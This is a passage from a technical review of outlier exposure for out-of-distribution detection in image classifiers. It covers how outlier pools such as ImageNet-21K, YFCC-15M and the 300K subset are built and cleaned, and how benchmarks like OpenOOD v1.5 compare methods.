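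If a third of the pool showed ID classes, spread evenly over all 1,000, the value would be about 0.86 for each class. That loss is mild, since a clean outlier would still get about 0.001 and the two groups would remain easy to separate. An uneven spread does more harm, as a class with ten times its even share would drop to about 0.38. These are worst cases, because a network can often distinguish an orange in the background from a close-up of one. Contamination alone therefore seems too weak to explain a complete failure on ImageNet-1K, but it could ruin detection for particular classes.

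### Building a split of ImageNet-21K

A pool for an ImageNet-1K classifier should exclude the known classes and keep as many other images as possible. Removing the ImageNet-1K images, as was done in 2018, is only the first of several steps.

1. Remove the 1,000 classes themselves. It is safer to match WordNet's identifiers than names, since ImageNet-1K has two classes called "crane", a bird and a machine.
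2. Remove their descendants in WordNet. The class "quail" is in ImageNet-1K, and ImageNet-21K has a separate category for the bobwhite quail.
3. Remove their ancestors. After "German shepherd" is gone, its parent category "shepherd dog" remains, and many of the photographs there show German shepherds. The same applies to "dog" further up. Only the images filed directly under an ancestor should go. Deleting everything below "dog" would discard the unfamiliar breeds, which are the most instructive outliers.
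4. Remove categories that overlap in meaning without being related in the tree. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that "police dog" is neither parent nor child of another dog category, yet mostly shows German shepherds. "Alley cat" is a similar case, and so are "pickle" beside the class "cucumber" and "orange tree" beside "orange".
5. Remove near-duplicates, such as the same photograph at another size or with a different crop. Comparing thumbnails or network features finds most of them. The comparison should cover the ID training images, the ID test images and every OOD test set.
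6. Look at a random sample for mislabelled images and for known objects in the background, and report the share found.

A duplicate of an ID training image does more harm than an ordinary lookalike because the network would have to give the same picture both a confident label and a uniform prediction. If it were trained on both copies equally often, the loss would be lowest at a confidence of about 0.67.

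Automating the last step by running an ImageNet-1K classifier over the pool and deleting every image it recognises with confidence would remove the known objects, but also the unknown ones it mistakes for known. Those mistakes are the errors OE is meant to correct. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that only manual checking gives a clean and difficult test set. A pool can tolerate some contamination, so checking the categories and a sample of the images by hand should be enough.

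The name "ImageNet-21K" also covers more than one collection. The 2011 version has 21,841 categories and about 14 million images. In 2021 the ImageNet team released a revision with 19,167 categories, after removing most of the categories for people. Tal Ridnik and co-workers published ImageNet-21K-P in the same year to make pretraining easier. They dropped every category with fewer than 500 images, which removed about half of the categories but only a small part of the images. This is a questionable trade-off for OE, because variety matters more than volume. Removing the people categories is also a loss for OE, because ImageNet-1K has very few classes of people, so most photographs of people are legitimate outliers for its classifiers.

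The ImageNet team also published a version of ImageNet-1K with blurred faces. Training on it with an older, unblurred outlier pool would give the network a new cue, since only the outliers would have sharp faces.

### Test sets from the same source

An ImageNet-21K pool overlaps with some of the most common OOD test sets. ImageNet-O consists of 2,000 ImageNet-21K images outside ImageNet-1K, selected because a standard network confidently classified them as known objects. SSB-hard, part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, has 1,000 ImageNet-21K categories chosen by their distance from ImageNet-1K in the WordNet tree. Unless the researcher removes these test images from the pool, a good score shows only that the network has memorized its training data.

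More test sets now draw on the same collections as these outlier pools. ImageNet-OOD, which *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes as a manually checked test set, has 31,807 images from 637 categories of ImageNet-21K. Even NINCO, the test set that Bitterwolf and colleagues built after their audit, takes one of its 64 classes from ImageNet-21K and three from Places.

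Removing every category used in SSB-hard and ImageNet-OOD would take at most 1,637 categories out of ImageNet-21K, less than a tenth of the total. However, test designers choose categories close to ImageNet-1K, and these are also the best training outliers for near-OOD detection, so losing them does more harm than losing the same number of other categories. Another solution is to take the pool from ImageNet-1K itself. Benchmarks with the ImageNet-800 pool use 200 of the 1,000 classes as ID data and the other 800 as the pool, and take their test sets from outside ImageNet-1K.

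### OpenImage-O is a test set

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, built OpenImage-O, an out-of-distribution (OOD) test set for ImageNet-1K that did not start from a list of categories. They drew it from the 125,436 test images of Open Images, a collection of Flickr photographs gathered without predefined names or tags. For each image, labellers saw the ten classes that an ImageNet-1K classifier ranked most likely, with the most similar ImageNet picture from each. They then marked the image as belonging to one of the ten, belonging to none, or difficult. At least two labellers judged each image independently, and the test set consists of the 17,632 images they agreed were OOD.

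OpenImage-O was designed to make it hard for a detector to score well by exploiting features the images share, as it can on a single-theme set such as textures. Wang and colleagues compared nine detectors on one network and took the gap between the best and average AUROC as a sign of such exploitation. The gap was 5.6 points on OpenImage-O, 6.1 on iNaturalist plants, 10.5 on textures and 14.4 on ImageNet-O. This evidence is indirect, since a large gap can also mean that one detector really is better. The audit gives the set stronger support, with an error rate of 4.9%, the lowest of the varied collections. Some of the remaining errors probably arose because labellers were shown only the classifier's ten top-ranked classes and could miss a known object from outside them.

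Wang and colleagues use OpenImage-O only for testing, and their method trains on no outliers. OpenImage-O would make a poor outlier pool anyway, because its 17,632 images are few for a classifier trained on more than a million. A network trained on it also could no longer be tested on it. Training on one half and testing on the other would only partly solve this, because both halves come from the same source, were prepared the same way and were labelled with the same idea of what counts as unknown.

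Open Images has millions of training images, which look more suitable but have a worse contamination problem. Both labellers confirmed only 14% of the test images as OOD. If the training images are similar, the other 86% would include difficult and disputed pictures as well as ID images. Even if that 86% all showed known classes, spread evenly across them, the best confidence on ID images would be about 0.70, so OE might still work. A good result on OpenImage-O would still be hard to interpret, because the pool and the test set would both come from the same Flickr photographs.

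### Places, YFCC-15M and LAION

Places365 is easy to obtain for research, and its 1.8 million images are enough that a network will not memorise them quickly. Its human-checked scene labels make it simple to drop whole categories. However, its range is narrow, and the audit suggests that most of its photographs contain something from an ImageNet-1K class. Using it as a pool also rules out the many test sets made from Places and makes other scene collections, such as LSUN, less convincing as tests of unfamiliar images.

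YFCC-15M offers more variety. It is a selection of about 15 million photographs from YFCC100M, a collection of some 100 million Creative Commons-licensed Flickr photographs and videos. The selection keeps photographs with a title or description in English, because it was first used to train models on pairs of images and text. It doesn't filter by what the photographs show. It also has no categories to remove, so a researcher who wants to exclude ImageNet-1K classes has to use a classifier or search the captions, which often name a place or a holiday instead of the object in view. The share of confirmed outliers is probably low, as it is in Open Images, since both collections consist of ordinary Flickr photographs. The two may also share some pictures, so a pool from YFCC-15M needs a check for duplicates before testing on OpenImage-O.

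Web collections such as LAION-5B are much larger, with 5.85 billion image-caption pairs. These pairs were filtered automatically, using a model trained on images and text to check that each caption matched its image. Most of them are unnecessary for OE, since a training run on ten million pool images would use less than 0.2% of the collection. LAION also distributes links rather than images, so as web pages disappear, two researchers who download the pool a year apart get different images. The 300K subset avoids this problem because it is one fixed file.

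Nobody can inspect a collection this large by hand, and the same problem ended Tiny Images. LAION took its datasets offline in December 2023, after Stanford researchers found links to suspected child sexual abuse material, and released a cleaned version in 2024. Someone who needs a varied pool could take a few hundred thousand images from a web collection, check them and share the fixed set where the licences allow.

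### MixOE and a pool for fine-grained classes

In *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) asked whether a generic pool helps classifiers that distinguish only varieties of one thing, such as species of bird. They trained separate classifiers on datasets of aircraft, cars, butterflies and North American birds. They tested each classifier on held-out classes from its own dataset as near-OOD images and on the other three datasets as far-OOD images.

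Zhang and colleagues used WebVision 1.0 as their pool, which consists of images found by searching Google and Flickr for the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes. They used the WordNet identifiers of the search terms to remove about 491,000 images related to aircraft, cars, butterflies or birds, which left about 1.95 million. The datasets have only 5,000 to 7,500 training images each, so ten passes of fine-tuning with their method, MixOE, used at most 70,000 pool images.

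MixOE blends each pool image with an ID image, either by averaging their pixels or by pasting a rectangle from one into the other. If a share $m$ of the mixture comes from the ID image, the target is

$$m \cdot y + (1-m)\cdot u,$$

where $y$ puts all the probability on the correct class and $u$ is uniform. For an even mixture and 200 classes, the target for the correct class is 0.5025. The confidence should therefore fall gradually on the way from a known bird to an unrelated photograph, and pass through the region where unknown birds are likely to lie.

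The table shows the change relative to MSP, in percentage points, in the share of outliers rejected when the classifier accepts 95% of ID images. Each value is averaged over three choices of held-back classes. The MixOE columns are for the version that pastes rectangles.

| ID data | OE, far-OOD | OE, near-OOD | MixOE, far-OOD | MixOE, near-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | +27.6 | −1.3 | +28.0 | +8.0 |
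| Cars | +12.5 | −3.6 | +12.5 | +12.8 |
| Butterflies | +4.9 | −1.8 | +5.4 | +7.4 |
| Birds | +29.3 | −1.0 | +23.2 | +4.3 |

Plain OE made the classifiers much better at rejecting unrelated photographs and slightly worse at rejecting unknown varieties. The Places365 classifier had shown the same pattern with Places69. MixOE improved both, but unknown varieties are still hard to reject. In the first of the three bird splits, it raised the share of unknown birds rejected from 22.6% to only 27.7%.

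The filter makes this a strict test, but it also removes the images most likely to help. Other birds would be informative outliers for a bird classifier, though an expert would have to keep the known species out of the pool. Even with the filter, the network had already learned something about the test categories, because Zhang and colleagues started from weights trained on ImageNet, which has many classes of birds and several of butterflies, aircraft and cars. Every method in the comparison shared that advantage, so it affects the absolute scores more than the ranking.

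WebVision suits these four tasks because its makers also searched for things outside the tasks' classes. It would be nearly the worst possible choice for an ImageNet-1K classifier, because every search term used to collect it names one of the classifier's classes.

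## 2021 to 2024: benchmarks fix the pool and forbid shared categories

While researchers developing new methods chose their own outlier pools, Jingkang Yang of Nanyang Technological University and co-authors published three benchmarks that specify the training outliers as well as the test sets. The first two used Tiny ImageNet both as the outlier pool and as a source of test images. The third, OpenOOD v1.5, replaced it with pools meant to share no categories with the test sets.

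### Relabelling test images by what they show

Researchers usually tested detectors by treating one dataset as ID and every image in another as OOD. Tiny ImageNet was a common OOD test set for CIFAR-10, although its 200 classes include six breeds of dog and three kinds of cat. To get a perfect score, a detector had to tell CIFAR's dogs from Tiny ImageNet's dogs. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) therefore relabelled the test images by content in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

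"Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection" first moves whole classes, such as golden retrievers and tabby cats, to the in-distribution (ID) side. It then moves single images from the remaining classes if they contain an ID object, such as a dog in a bucket. For CIFAR-10, it moves 1,207 of the 10,000 Tiny ImageNet images, 1,305 of the 36,500 Places365 images and two of the 10,000 LSUN images. For CIFAR-100, it moves 2,502, 2,727 and 2,429 images from the same three datasets, respectively. A detector has to accept the moved images instead of rejecting them.

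They also switched from nearest-neighbour resizing to smoother bilinear interpolation when shrinking the test images. The table shows how FPR95 (in percent, with ID images as the positive class) rose as they changed the test for CIFAR-10 classifiers step by step. ODIN rescales the logits and slightly alters each image before scoring it. MCD trains two classifiers on top of one network to produce different outputs for outliers.

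| Tiny ImageNet images used as the test | ODIN | Energy | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set, nearest-neighbour | 0.46 | 1.56 | 0.01 |
| Validation set, nearest-neighbour | 14.3 | 22.8 | 59.1 |
| Validation set, bilinear | 49.9 | 45.6 | 61.5 |
| Validation set, bilinear, relabelled | 55.0 | 50.6 | 68.6 |

Relabelling, which gave the benchmark its name, added only five to seven points. For ODIN and the energy score, most of the increase came from earlier steps, the largest being the change in resizing. For MCD, nearly all the increase came from replacing the test photographs with validation photographs. Both sets show the same 200 classes, so their content is unlikely to explain the difference. The older test files may have had other traces of how they were prepared, but Yang and colleagues do not investigate this.

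### OE with a pool that contains ID images

Yang and colleagues used the Tiny ImageNet training set as the pool without removing the CIFAR classes. They argue that a web crawler can easily collect millions of images but that cleaning them is expensive, so a realistic pool contains both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images.

Their own method, UDG, tries to sort the mixture during training. In every pass, it groups all training images, labelled and unlabelled, by feature similarity. If labelled images of one class make up more than 80% of a group, the unlabelled images in that group receive that class's label and join the ID data. The remaining unlabelled images serve as outliers, as in OE. The network also learns to predict which group each image belongs to.

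For CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 trained for 100 passes, the FPR95 values were:

| OOD test set | MSP | OE | UDG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 52.3 | 51.2 | 20.4 |
| SVHN | 50.3 | 20.9 | 13.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.2 | 58.5 | 47.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 65.3 | 59.0 | 50.2 |
| LSUN | 58.6 | 58.0 | 42.1 |
| Places365 | 62.0 | 55.6 | 44.2 |
| Mean | 58.3 | 50.5 | 36.2 |

Most of the average improvement from OE came on house-number digits. OE's mean AUROC fell slightly, from 89.3% to 88.9%. On CIFAR-100, OE lowered mean FPR95 only from 81.5% to 80.1%.

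The Tiny ImageNet row is surprising, because the network had trained on outliers from all 200 classes in that test. The relabelling explains part of it. The ID side of the test consists of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,207 relabelled Tiny ImageNet pictures. If a network recognised every Tiny ImageNet picture by its origin and gave them all low confidence, in no particular order, it would have to accept about 54% of the relabelled pictures to accept 95% of the ID images, and would then accept about 54% of the outliers too. This limits what a detector can gain by recognising the source. UDG did better than this limit, so it must have used content to some extent. OE did worse, and its AUROC of 87.7% is also well below the 94.6% that such a network would reach, so it had not learned to recognise the source perfectly.

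OE also reduced the classifier's accuracy from 94.9% to 91.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.7% to 70.5% on CIFAR-100. Yang and colleagues blame the ID images in the pool. When they added UDG's filter to OE, but not its extra prediction task, CIFAR-10 accuracy rose to 92.3% and FPR95 fell to 40.9%. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Transport for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) kept the mixed pool and proposed another way to separate the ID images from the outliers.

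### OpenOOD v1 and the overlap its successors admitted

*OpenOOD*, which compared 35 methods under common settings, again used the entire Tiny ImageNet training set as the outlier pool. Tiny ImageNet was also one of its two near-OOD test sets for each CIFAR dataset. *OpenOOD* removed images of CIFAR classes from the test set but not from the pool, which it describes as "not purely OOD".

In the October 2024 text on version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues admit that training and test outliers in the first version shared categories, and that this "silently turned OOD detection into a trivial supervised classification problem". If so, the methods that trained on the pool should have scored very well. The table compares near-OOD AUROC, in percent, between the two versions, which use the same two near-OOD datasets.

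| Method | CIFAR-10, v1 | CIFAR-10, v1.5 | CIFAR-100, v1 | CIFAR-100, v1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.9 | 88.0 | 80.1 | 80.3 |
| OE | 76.4 | 94.8 | 63.7 | 88.3 |
| MCD | 25.7 | 91.0 | 49.7 | 77.1 |
| UDG | 91.9 | 89.9 | 75.8 | 78.0 |

With shared categories, OE did worse than plain MSP, and MCD did worse than guessing on CIFAR-10. Both improved greatly without the overlap. The overlap was a design fault, but it did not inflate these scores.

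The ID images in the pool are one reason for the poor results, which is consistent with the better score of UDG, a method designed to filter them out. But something else in the training must also have differed or gone wrong, because OE's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only 51.4% in version 1, compared with 70.5% in the 2021 paper, although both used the same pool, type of network and number of passes. Version 1 reports one run per method and notes that the other outlier methods were not tuned for such a pool.

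They still concluded that "extra data seems not necessary" or needs more study. The comparison gave little support for the claim that extra data seems unnecessary, because it mainly showed that OE fails under one unsuitable set-up.

### The rule in version 1.5

OpenOOD released version 1.5 in June 2023. Zhang and colleagues had examined the test sets in more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent choice. They also object that some methods train or tune their settings on the test outliers. Their rule for the pool is

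$$\mathcal{Y}_{\text{pool}} \cap \mathcal{Y}_{\text{test}} = \varnothing,$$

where the two sets contain the categories of the training outliers and the test outliers. The same condition applies to the validation outliers, which researchers use to choose settings and to pick the best saved copy of a network. Zhang and colleagues assign the data as follows:

| ID data | Near-OOD tests | Far-OOD tests | Pool | Validation outliers |
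|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | TIN-597 | 20 Tiny ImageNet classes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | TIN-597 | 20 Tiny ImageNet classes |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | ImageNet-800 | Part of OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | None | Part of OpenImage-O |

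TIN-597 was made from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K by removing the 200 that are in Tiny ImageNet, then using WordNet to find and remove another 203 related to CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which left 597. The second filter covers both CIFAR datasets because each is used as an out-of-distribution test set for the other. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, removing ImageNet's trucks keeps in-distribution images out of the outlier pool, and removing its apples keeps out a CIFAR-100 test category.

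Zhang and colleagues say that the 597 classes overlap with none of the test categories, but neither filter targets Places365 or Textures. For example, ImageNet-1K has a honeycomb class, and Textures has a category called "honeycombed".

ImageNet-200 consists of the 200 classes of ImageNet-R, a test set that shows ImageNet objects in other styles. ImageNet-800 is the remaining 800 classes of ImageNet-1K. It needed no further filtering by category name, because the object test sets were already designed to exclude all 1,000 classes.

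Zhang and colleagues specify no pool for ImageNet-1K, explaining that it is hard to find images that do not overlap with the test sets and that no method that trains on outliers had been shown to work at that scale. Avoiding overlap is a practical difficulty, since most of ImageNet-21K remains after removing the test categories.

The validation outliers for the CIFAR benchmarks are 1,000 images from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes, which the makers removed from the test set. For the ImageNet benchmarks, they are 1,763 images from OpenImage-O, and the rest of OpenImage-O is a test set. Since OpenImage-O has no list of categories, this split does not separate categories as the CIFAR one does. Anyone who tunes on the validation images also sees images from the same source as one of the test sets.

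### Results with and without outliers

The next table gives AUROC and ID accuracy in percent. All networks are ResNet-18s, and the scores are averages over three training runs. The row "Best without a pool" gives the highest AUROC in each column among detectors and training methods that use no outliers, so its entries come from different methods.

| Method | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | CIFAR-100 accuracy | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far | ImageNet-200 accuracy |
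|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 | 90.73 | 95.06 | 80.27 | 77.76 | 77.25 | 83.34 | 90.13 | 86.37 |
| Best without a pool | 92.68 | 96.74 | – | 81.05 | 88.40 | – | 83.69 | 94.49 | – |
| OE | 94.82 | 96.00 | 94.63 | 88.30 | 81.41 | 76.84 | 84.84 | 89.02 | 85.82 |
| MCD | 91.03 | 91.00 | 94.95 | 77.07 | 74.72 | 75.83 | 83.62 | 88.94 | 86.12 |
| UDG | 89.91 | 94.06 | 92.36 | 78.02 | 79.59 | 71.54 | 74.30 | 82.09 | 68.11 |
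| MixOE | 88.73 | 91.93 | 94.55 | 80.95 | 76.40 | 75.13 | 82.62 | 88.27 | 85.71 |

OE has the highest near-OOD score on all three ID datasets but doesn't have the highest far-OOD score on any of them. This reverses the pattern in earlier experiments, where OE helped with digits and scenes but hardly at all with closely related objects. Its near-OOD lead is largest on CIFAR-100, where it beats the best method without a pool by 7.3 points. On ImageNet-200 the lead is 1.2 points, but only 0.7 over RegMixup, which blends ID training images and reaches 84.13% with MSP.

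On CIFAR-100, RotPred, which needs no outliers and learns to recognise how far an image has been rotated, beats OE by seven points on far-OOD images. On ImageNet-200, all four methods that train on outliers do worse than MSP, which requires only ordinary training.

The newer outlier methods do not improve on plain OE on this benchmark. MixOE, which had helped reject unknown varieties of birds and cars, gains less than a point over MSP on near-OOD images for the two CIFAR datasets and loses 0.7 points on ImageNet-200. UDG's filter can remove little from a pool that has already been cleaned for the benchmark, and UDG loses 18 points of accuracy on ImageNet-200.

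OE itself lowers accuracy by about half a point or less. With the uncleaned Tiny ImageNet pool, it had lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.2 on CIFAR-100. In the 2021 counts, 12% of the Tiny ImageNet test images showed a CIFAR-10 class and 25% showed a CIFAR-100 class, so the accuracy loss roughly follows the share of ID images. This supports Yang and colleagues' explanation, although the two papers may differ in other training details.

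### Why earlier papers report near-perfect scores

These scores look poor compared with older results. ODIN, the energy method and MCD had all reached an AUROC of at least 99.5% with CIFAR-10 as ID and Tiny ImageNet as OOD. In version 1.5, none of the three exceeds 91.1% on near-OOD images. Papers that used other pools also reported an FPR95 below 5% for several methods trained on CIFAR-10.

A change of pool can't explain all of this, because ODIN doesn't use one. Yang and colleagues tested the same released ODIN network, and its FPR95 rose from 0.46% to 55.0% only because the test images changed. Version 1.5 leaves out the old resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, whose artefacts make detection too easy, and artificial noise, which had improved OE's averages in 2018. It also reports results on near-OOD images separately, so that easier tests don't raise the mean.

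Comparing improvements is more informative than comparing final scores, though still rough. In 2018, OE raised the mean AUROC by 8.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.8 on CIFAR-100. In version 1.5, it raised the near-OOD score by 6.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.0 on CIFAR-100, and the far-OOD score by 5.3 and 3.7. Part of the difference may come from the pool, since TIN-597 contains mostly objects while 80 Million Tiny Images also contains many scenes. But the networks, training schedule and starting scores also changed.

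### Different categories, same source

The rule restricts categories but not the source of the images. TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet both consist of ImageNet photographs, while the CIFAR images come from 80 Million Tiny Images. A network can therefore satisfy the training objective by learning to recognise ImageNet photographs, and then reject Tiny ImageNet without learning to detect unfamiliar objects.

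Zhang and colleagues attribute OE's lead on CIFAR-100 to the similarity between TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet. We can roughly estimate the strength of this effect from the near-OOD score, which is the average of the AUROCs for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. OE averaged 88.30% in version 1.5. In the 2021 benchmark, it reached 78.9% on CIFAR-10 images, hardly better than the 78.3% for MSP. If it did equally well on CIFAR-10 in version 1.5, its score on Tiny ImageNet must have been about 97.7%. A lower score on CIFAR-10 would imply an even higher one on Tiny ImageNet.

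By this estimate, OE barely improved detection on the half of the near-OOD test that shares its source with the ID data, but rejected the other half almost perfectly. Both halves show objects outside the classifier's classes, so the objects being unfamiliar does not alone explain the gap.

Visual similarity is another possible explanation besides shared source, since an ImageNet class in the pool may closely resemble a differently named one in the test. Testing an OE classifier on the 1,203 Tiny ImageNet pictures that Zhang and colleagues removed from the CIFAR-10 benchmark could separate the two explanations, because those pictures show CIFAR-10 classes such as cats and dogs. The classifier has learned to recognise the source if it gives them the same low confidence as other Tiny ImageNet pictures, and has learned something about their content if it accepts them.

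The validation images may add to the advantage. They also come from Tiny ImageNet, so picking whichever saved copy of the network scores best on them favours a copy that recognises ImageNet photographs.

ImageNet-800 should not give the same advantage, even though SSB-hard, one of the near-OOD test sets, also comes from ImageNet. The ID images come from ImageNet-1K too, so a network can't separate them from the pool by source. The results fit this account, since OE raised the near-OOD score by only 1.5 points on ImageNet-200, compared with 8.0 on CIFAR-100. The two benchmarks also differ in image size and test sets, so the comparison is only suggestive.

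The problem with ImageNet-800 is that its classes appear in many test images, even though the category names are disjoint. Bitterwolf and colleagues found a class from ImageNet-1K in 41.6% of the SSB-hard images they sampled. If those images were spread evenly across the 1,000 classes, about a third of the test images would show a class from the pool, and another 8% would show one of the classifier's own 200 classes.

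### How later work treats extra data

Zhang and colleagues put methods trained on outliers in their own section of the results table and mark the best score in each section. OpenOOD's code repository also lists "Training With Extra Data" as a separate category. A reader can therefore compare OE with MCD or UDG, which used the same pool, before judging whether the pool helped.

ImageNet-1K has no prescribed pool, so none of the four methods has a score on it. A paper can report results for a new method there without comparing it with OE. Xiong (2025), in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, tests a new training method on version 1.5 and compares it with MOS and RegMixup, neither of which uses outlier data. Regmi (2026), in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, makes outliers from the training images, which avoids having to choose an outside collection.

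Researchers still use collected pools when they can divide a single dataset, as in the ImageNet-1K setting of *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

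## 2024: experiments that change only the pool

When every paper on a benchmark trains with the same pool, readers can compare methods but can't tell how much of a score comes from the pool. Measuring the pool's effect requires changing only the pool and keeping the ID data, network, method and test sets the same. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers using either the 300K subset or YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million Flickr photographs, as the OE pool. For larger images, they compared YFCC-15M with Places.

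### The 300K subset and YFCC-15M on CIFAR-10

The table gives the AUROC in percent, averaged over five runs, for ResNet-18s that use MSP as the outlier score. LSUN-C and LSUN-R are the cropped and shrunk versions of the LSUN scenes.

| OOD test set | Without OE | OE, 300K subset | OE, YFCC-15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 93.65 | 99.21 | 98.96 |
| Textures | 91.35 | 98.81 | 99.50 |
| LSUN-C | 95.49 | 99.02 | 98.17 |
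| LSUN-R | 94.88 | 98.52 | 94.44 |
| iSUN | 94.33 | 98.55 | 94.50 |
| Places365 | 90.77 | 97.29 | 99.61 |
| Mean | 93.41 | 98.57 | 97.53 |

Both pools improve the mean, and the 300K subset leads by about one point. Chance variation between runs probably doesn't explain the lead. *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) reports a nearly identical score of 98.56% for OE with the subset on CIFAR-10, with a spread of only 0.07 points over five runs.

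The subset's lead depends entirely on LSUN-R and iSUN, where it is about four points better. Without those two sets, YFCC-15M has the higher mean, 99.06% against 98.58%. On Places365, a classifier trained with YFCC-15M ranks only 0.39% of the pairs of ID and OOD images in the wrong order, compared with 2.71% for the subset, but on LSUN-R and iSUN it does about as well as a classifier trained without OE. YFCC-15M would therefore look like the better pool in a paper that tested only on Places365 and Textures.

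The comparison also depends on the scoring rule. With ODIN, the subset's lead grows from 1.0 to 4.2 points. The order reverses with ReAct, which caps unusually large values inside the network before computing the logits. When the largest logit after capping is the score, the classifier trained with the subset falls to 86.89%, while the one trained with YFCC-15M stays at 97.53%.

The low ReAct figures are doubtful. For LSUN-C, the supplement by Wang and colleagues lists an AUROC of 79.46% and an OSCR of 93.49%. OSCR is also an area under a curve, but it counts an accepted ID image only if the classifier also classifies it correctly, so it can't exceed the same detector's AUROC. The two numbers must come from different settings, perhaps different caps.

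### Held-out classes

Wang and colleagues also tested on held-out classes, where a classifier trains on some classes and has to flag images from others. In the CIFAR-10 test, it trains on six of the ten classes, and the other four are the outliers. In CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, it trains on four CIFAR-10 classes, and the outliers are ten or fifty classes from CIFAR-100. The Tiny ImageNet test splits that dataset's 200 classes into training classes and outliers.

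| Held-out test | Without OE | OE, 300K subset | OE, YFCC-15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.78 | 96.29 | 90.17 |
| CIFAR+10 | 93.81 | 99.29 | 91.21 |
| CIFAR+50 | 90.20 | 98.70 | 88.17 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 79.82 | 78.67 | 80.54 |
| Mean | 88.90 | 93.24 | 87.52 |

The average gap between the pools is now 5.7 points, and YFCC-15M does worse than no OE at all. Again, the order of the pools depends on the test. The subset beats YFCC-15M by 6 to 11 points on the three CIFAR tests but loses to it on Tiny ImageNet, where the subset is slightly worse than ordinary training. The gain from YFCC-15M on Tiny ImageNet may have little to do with outliers, because that classifier also recognised its known classes better, with 87.3% accuracy against 83.4% for the other two.

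### Scenes, filters, resizing or source?

Wang and colleagues attribute the subset's success to its similarity to the test outliers. The individual scores can help identify what kind of similarity could matter, but these experiments did not directly test any of the following explanations.

Scene content explains only one result, YFCC-15M's win on Places365. The 300K subset excludes the classes in Places and LSUN, while YFCC-15M still contains streets and beaches. YFCC-15M does not win on the other three scene collections, though it should if scenes in the pool were decisive.

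The filter for CIFAR classes reduces the subset's coverage of the test categories, so better coverage can't explain the held-out results. If the filter worked, the subset contains none of the classes in CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, yet training with it reached 99.29% and 98.70%, respectively. The filter could still help by keeping the known classes out of the pool, which nobody did for YFCC-15M, but that effect is probably small. Even if a fifth of the YFCC-15M photographs could pass for one of four known classes, spread evenly among them, the loss with $\lambda = 0.5$ would be lowest at a confidence of about 0.93 on ID images.

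Resizing is a more plausible explanation for the results on LSUN-R and iSUN. YFCC-15M trails the subset by 0.9 points on cropped LSUN scenes and by 4.1 on shrunk ones. LSUN-R and iSUN usually come as ready-made small files, whereas researchers shrink the Places365 and Textures photographs themselves, perhaps with the same code they use for the pool. A network that had learned the traces that code leaves in images would do very well on Places365 and Textures but gain nothing on LSUN-R and iSUN, as happened with YFCC-15M.

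A shared source could explain the held-out results. The subset and CIFAR both come from Tiny Images, so a network trained to separate them has to learn something about what the pictures show, and that knowledge carries over to unfamiliar CIFAR classes. A network can separate Flickr photographs from CIFAR pictures by cruder differences, which don't help when the outliers are also CIFAR pictures. The accuracy on CIFAR-10 fits this explanation. It fell from 95.45% to 94.16% with the subset but was 95.47% with YFCC-15M, as one would expect if YFCC-15M were easier to separate from the ID data. The subset's advantage also disappears on Tiny ImageNet, where the ID images come from a different source.

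### The 300K subset and downsampled ImageNet on CIFAR-100

Other papers have replaced the 300K subset while keeping the method. *OpenMix* (2023) substitutes noise, computer-generated blobs and CIFAR-100, but to detect a classifier's own mistakes on ID images. The swap in *DOS* is closer to that of Wang and colleagues. On CIFAR-100, it compares the subset with ImageNet-RC, the pool of 32×32 crops from 64×64 ImageNet photographs. All networks are DenseNet-101s trained for 100 passes, with one pool image for each ID image. The table gives the FPR95 in percent for plain OE, with ID images as the positive class.

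| OOD test set | MSP alone | OE, 300K subset | OE, ImageNet-RC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 83.3 | 42.6 | 19.7 |
| LSUN-C | 78.6 | 34.1 | 0.6 |
| Textures | 86.9 | 57.0 | 8.8 |
| Places365 | 83.0 | 54.7 | 30.9 |
| LSUN-R | 82.3 | 45.7 | 0.0 |
| iSUN | 84.2 | 48.6 | 0.0 |
| Mean | 83.0 | 47.1 | 10.0 |

The mean AUROC rises from 90.1% with the subset to 97.3% with ImageNet-RC, a far larger difference than the one-point gap on CIFAR-10. Resizing traces seem to explain the perfect scores on LSUN-R and iSUN, but ImageNet-RC also lowers the mean FPR95 on the other four sets, from 47.1% to 15.0%. The CIFAR classes left in ImageNet-RC do little harm to the classifier's accuracy, which is 73.7%, compared with 74.4% with the subset.

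*DOS* attributes the poor result to the small size of the subset. Its training run draws about five million pool images, so each image in the subset appears about 17 times. Each ImageNet-RC photograph appears about four times, usually with a different crop. Memorisation is therefore possible, but two other results make size an unlikely main cause.

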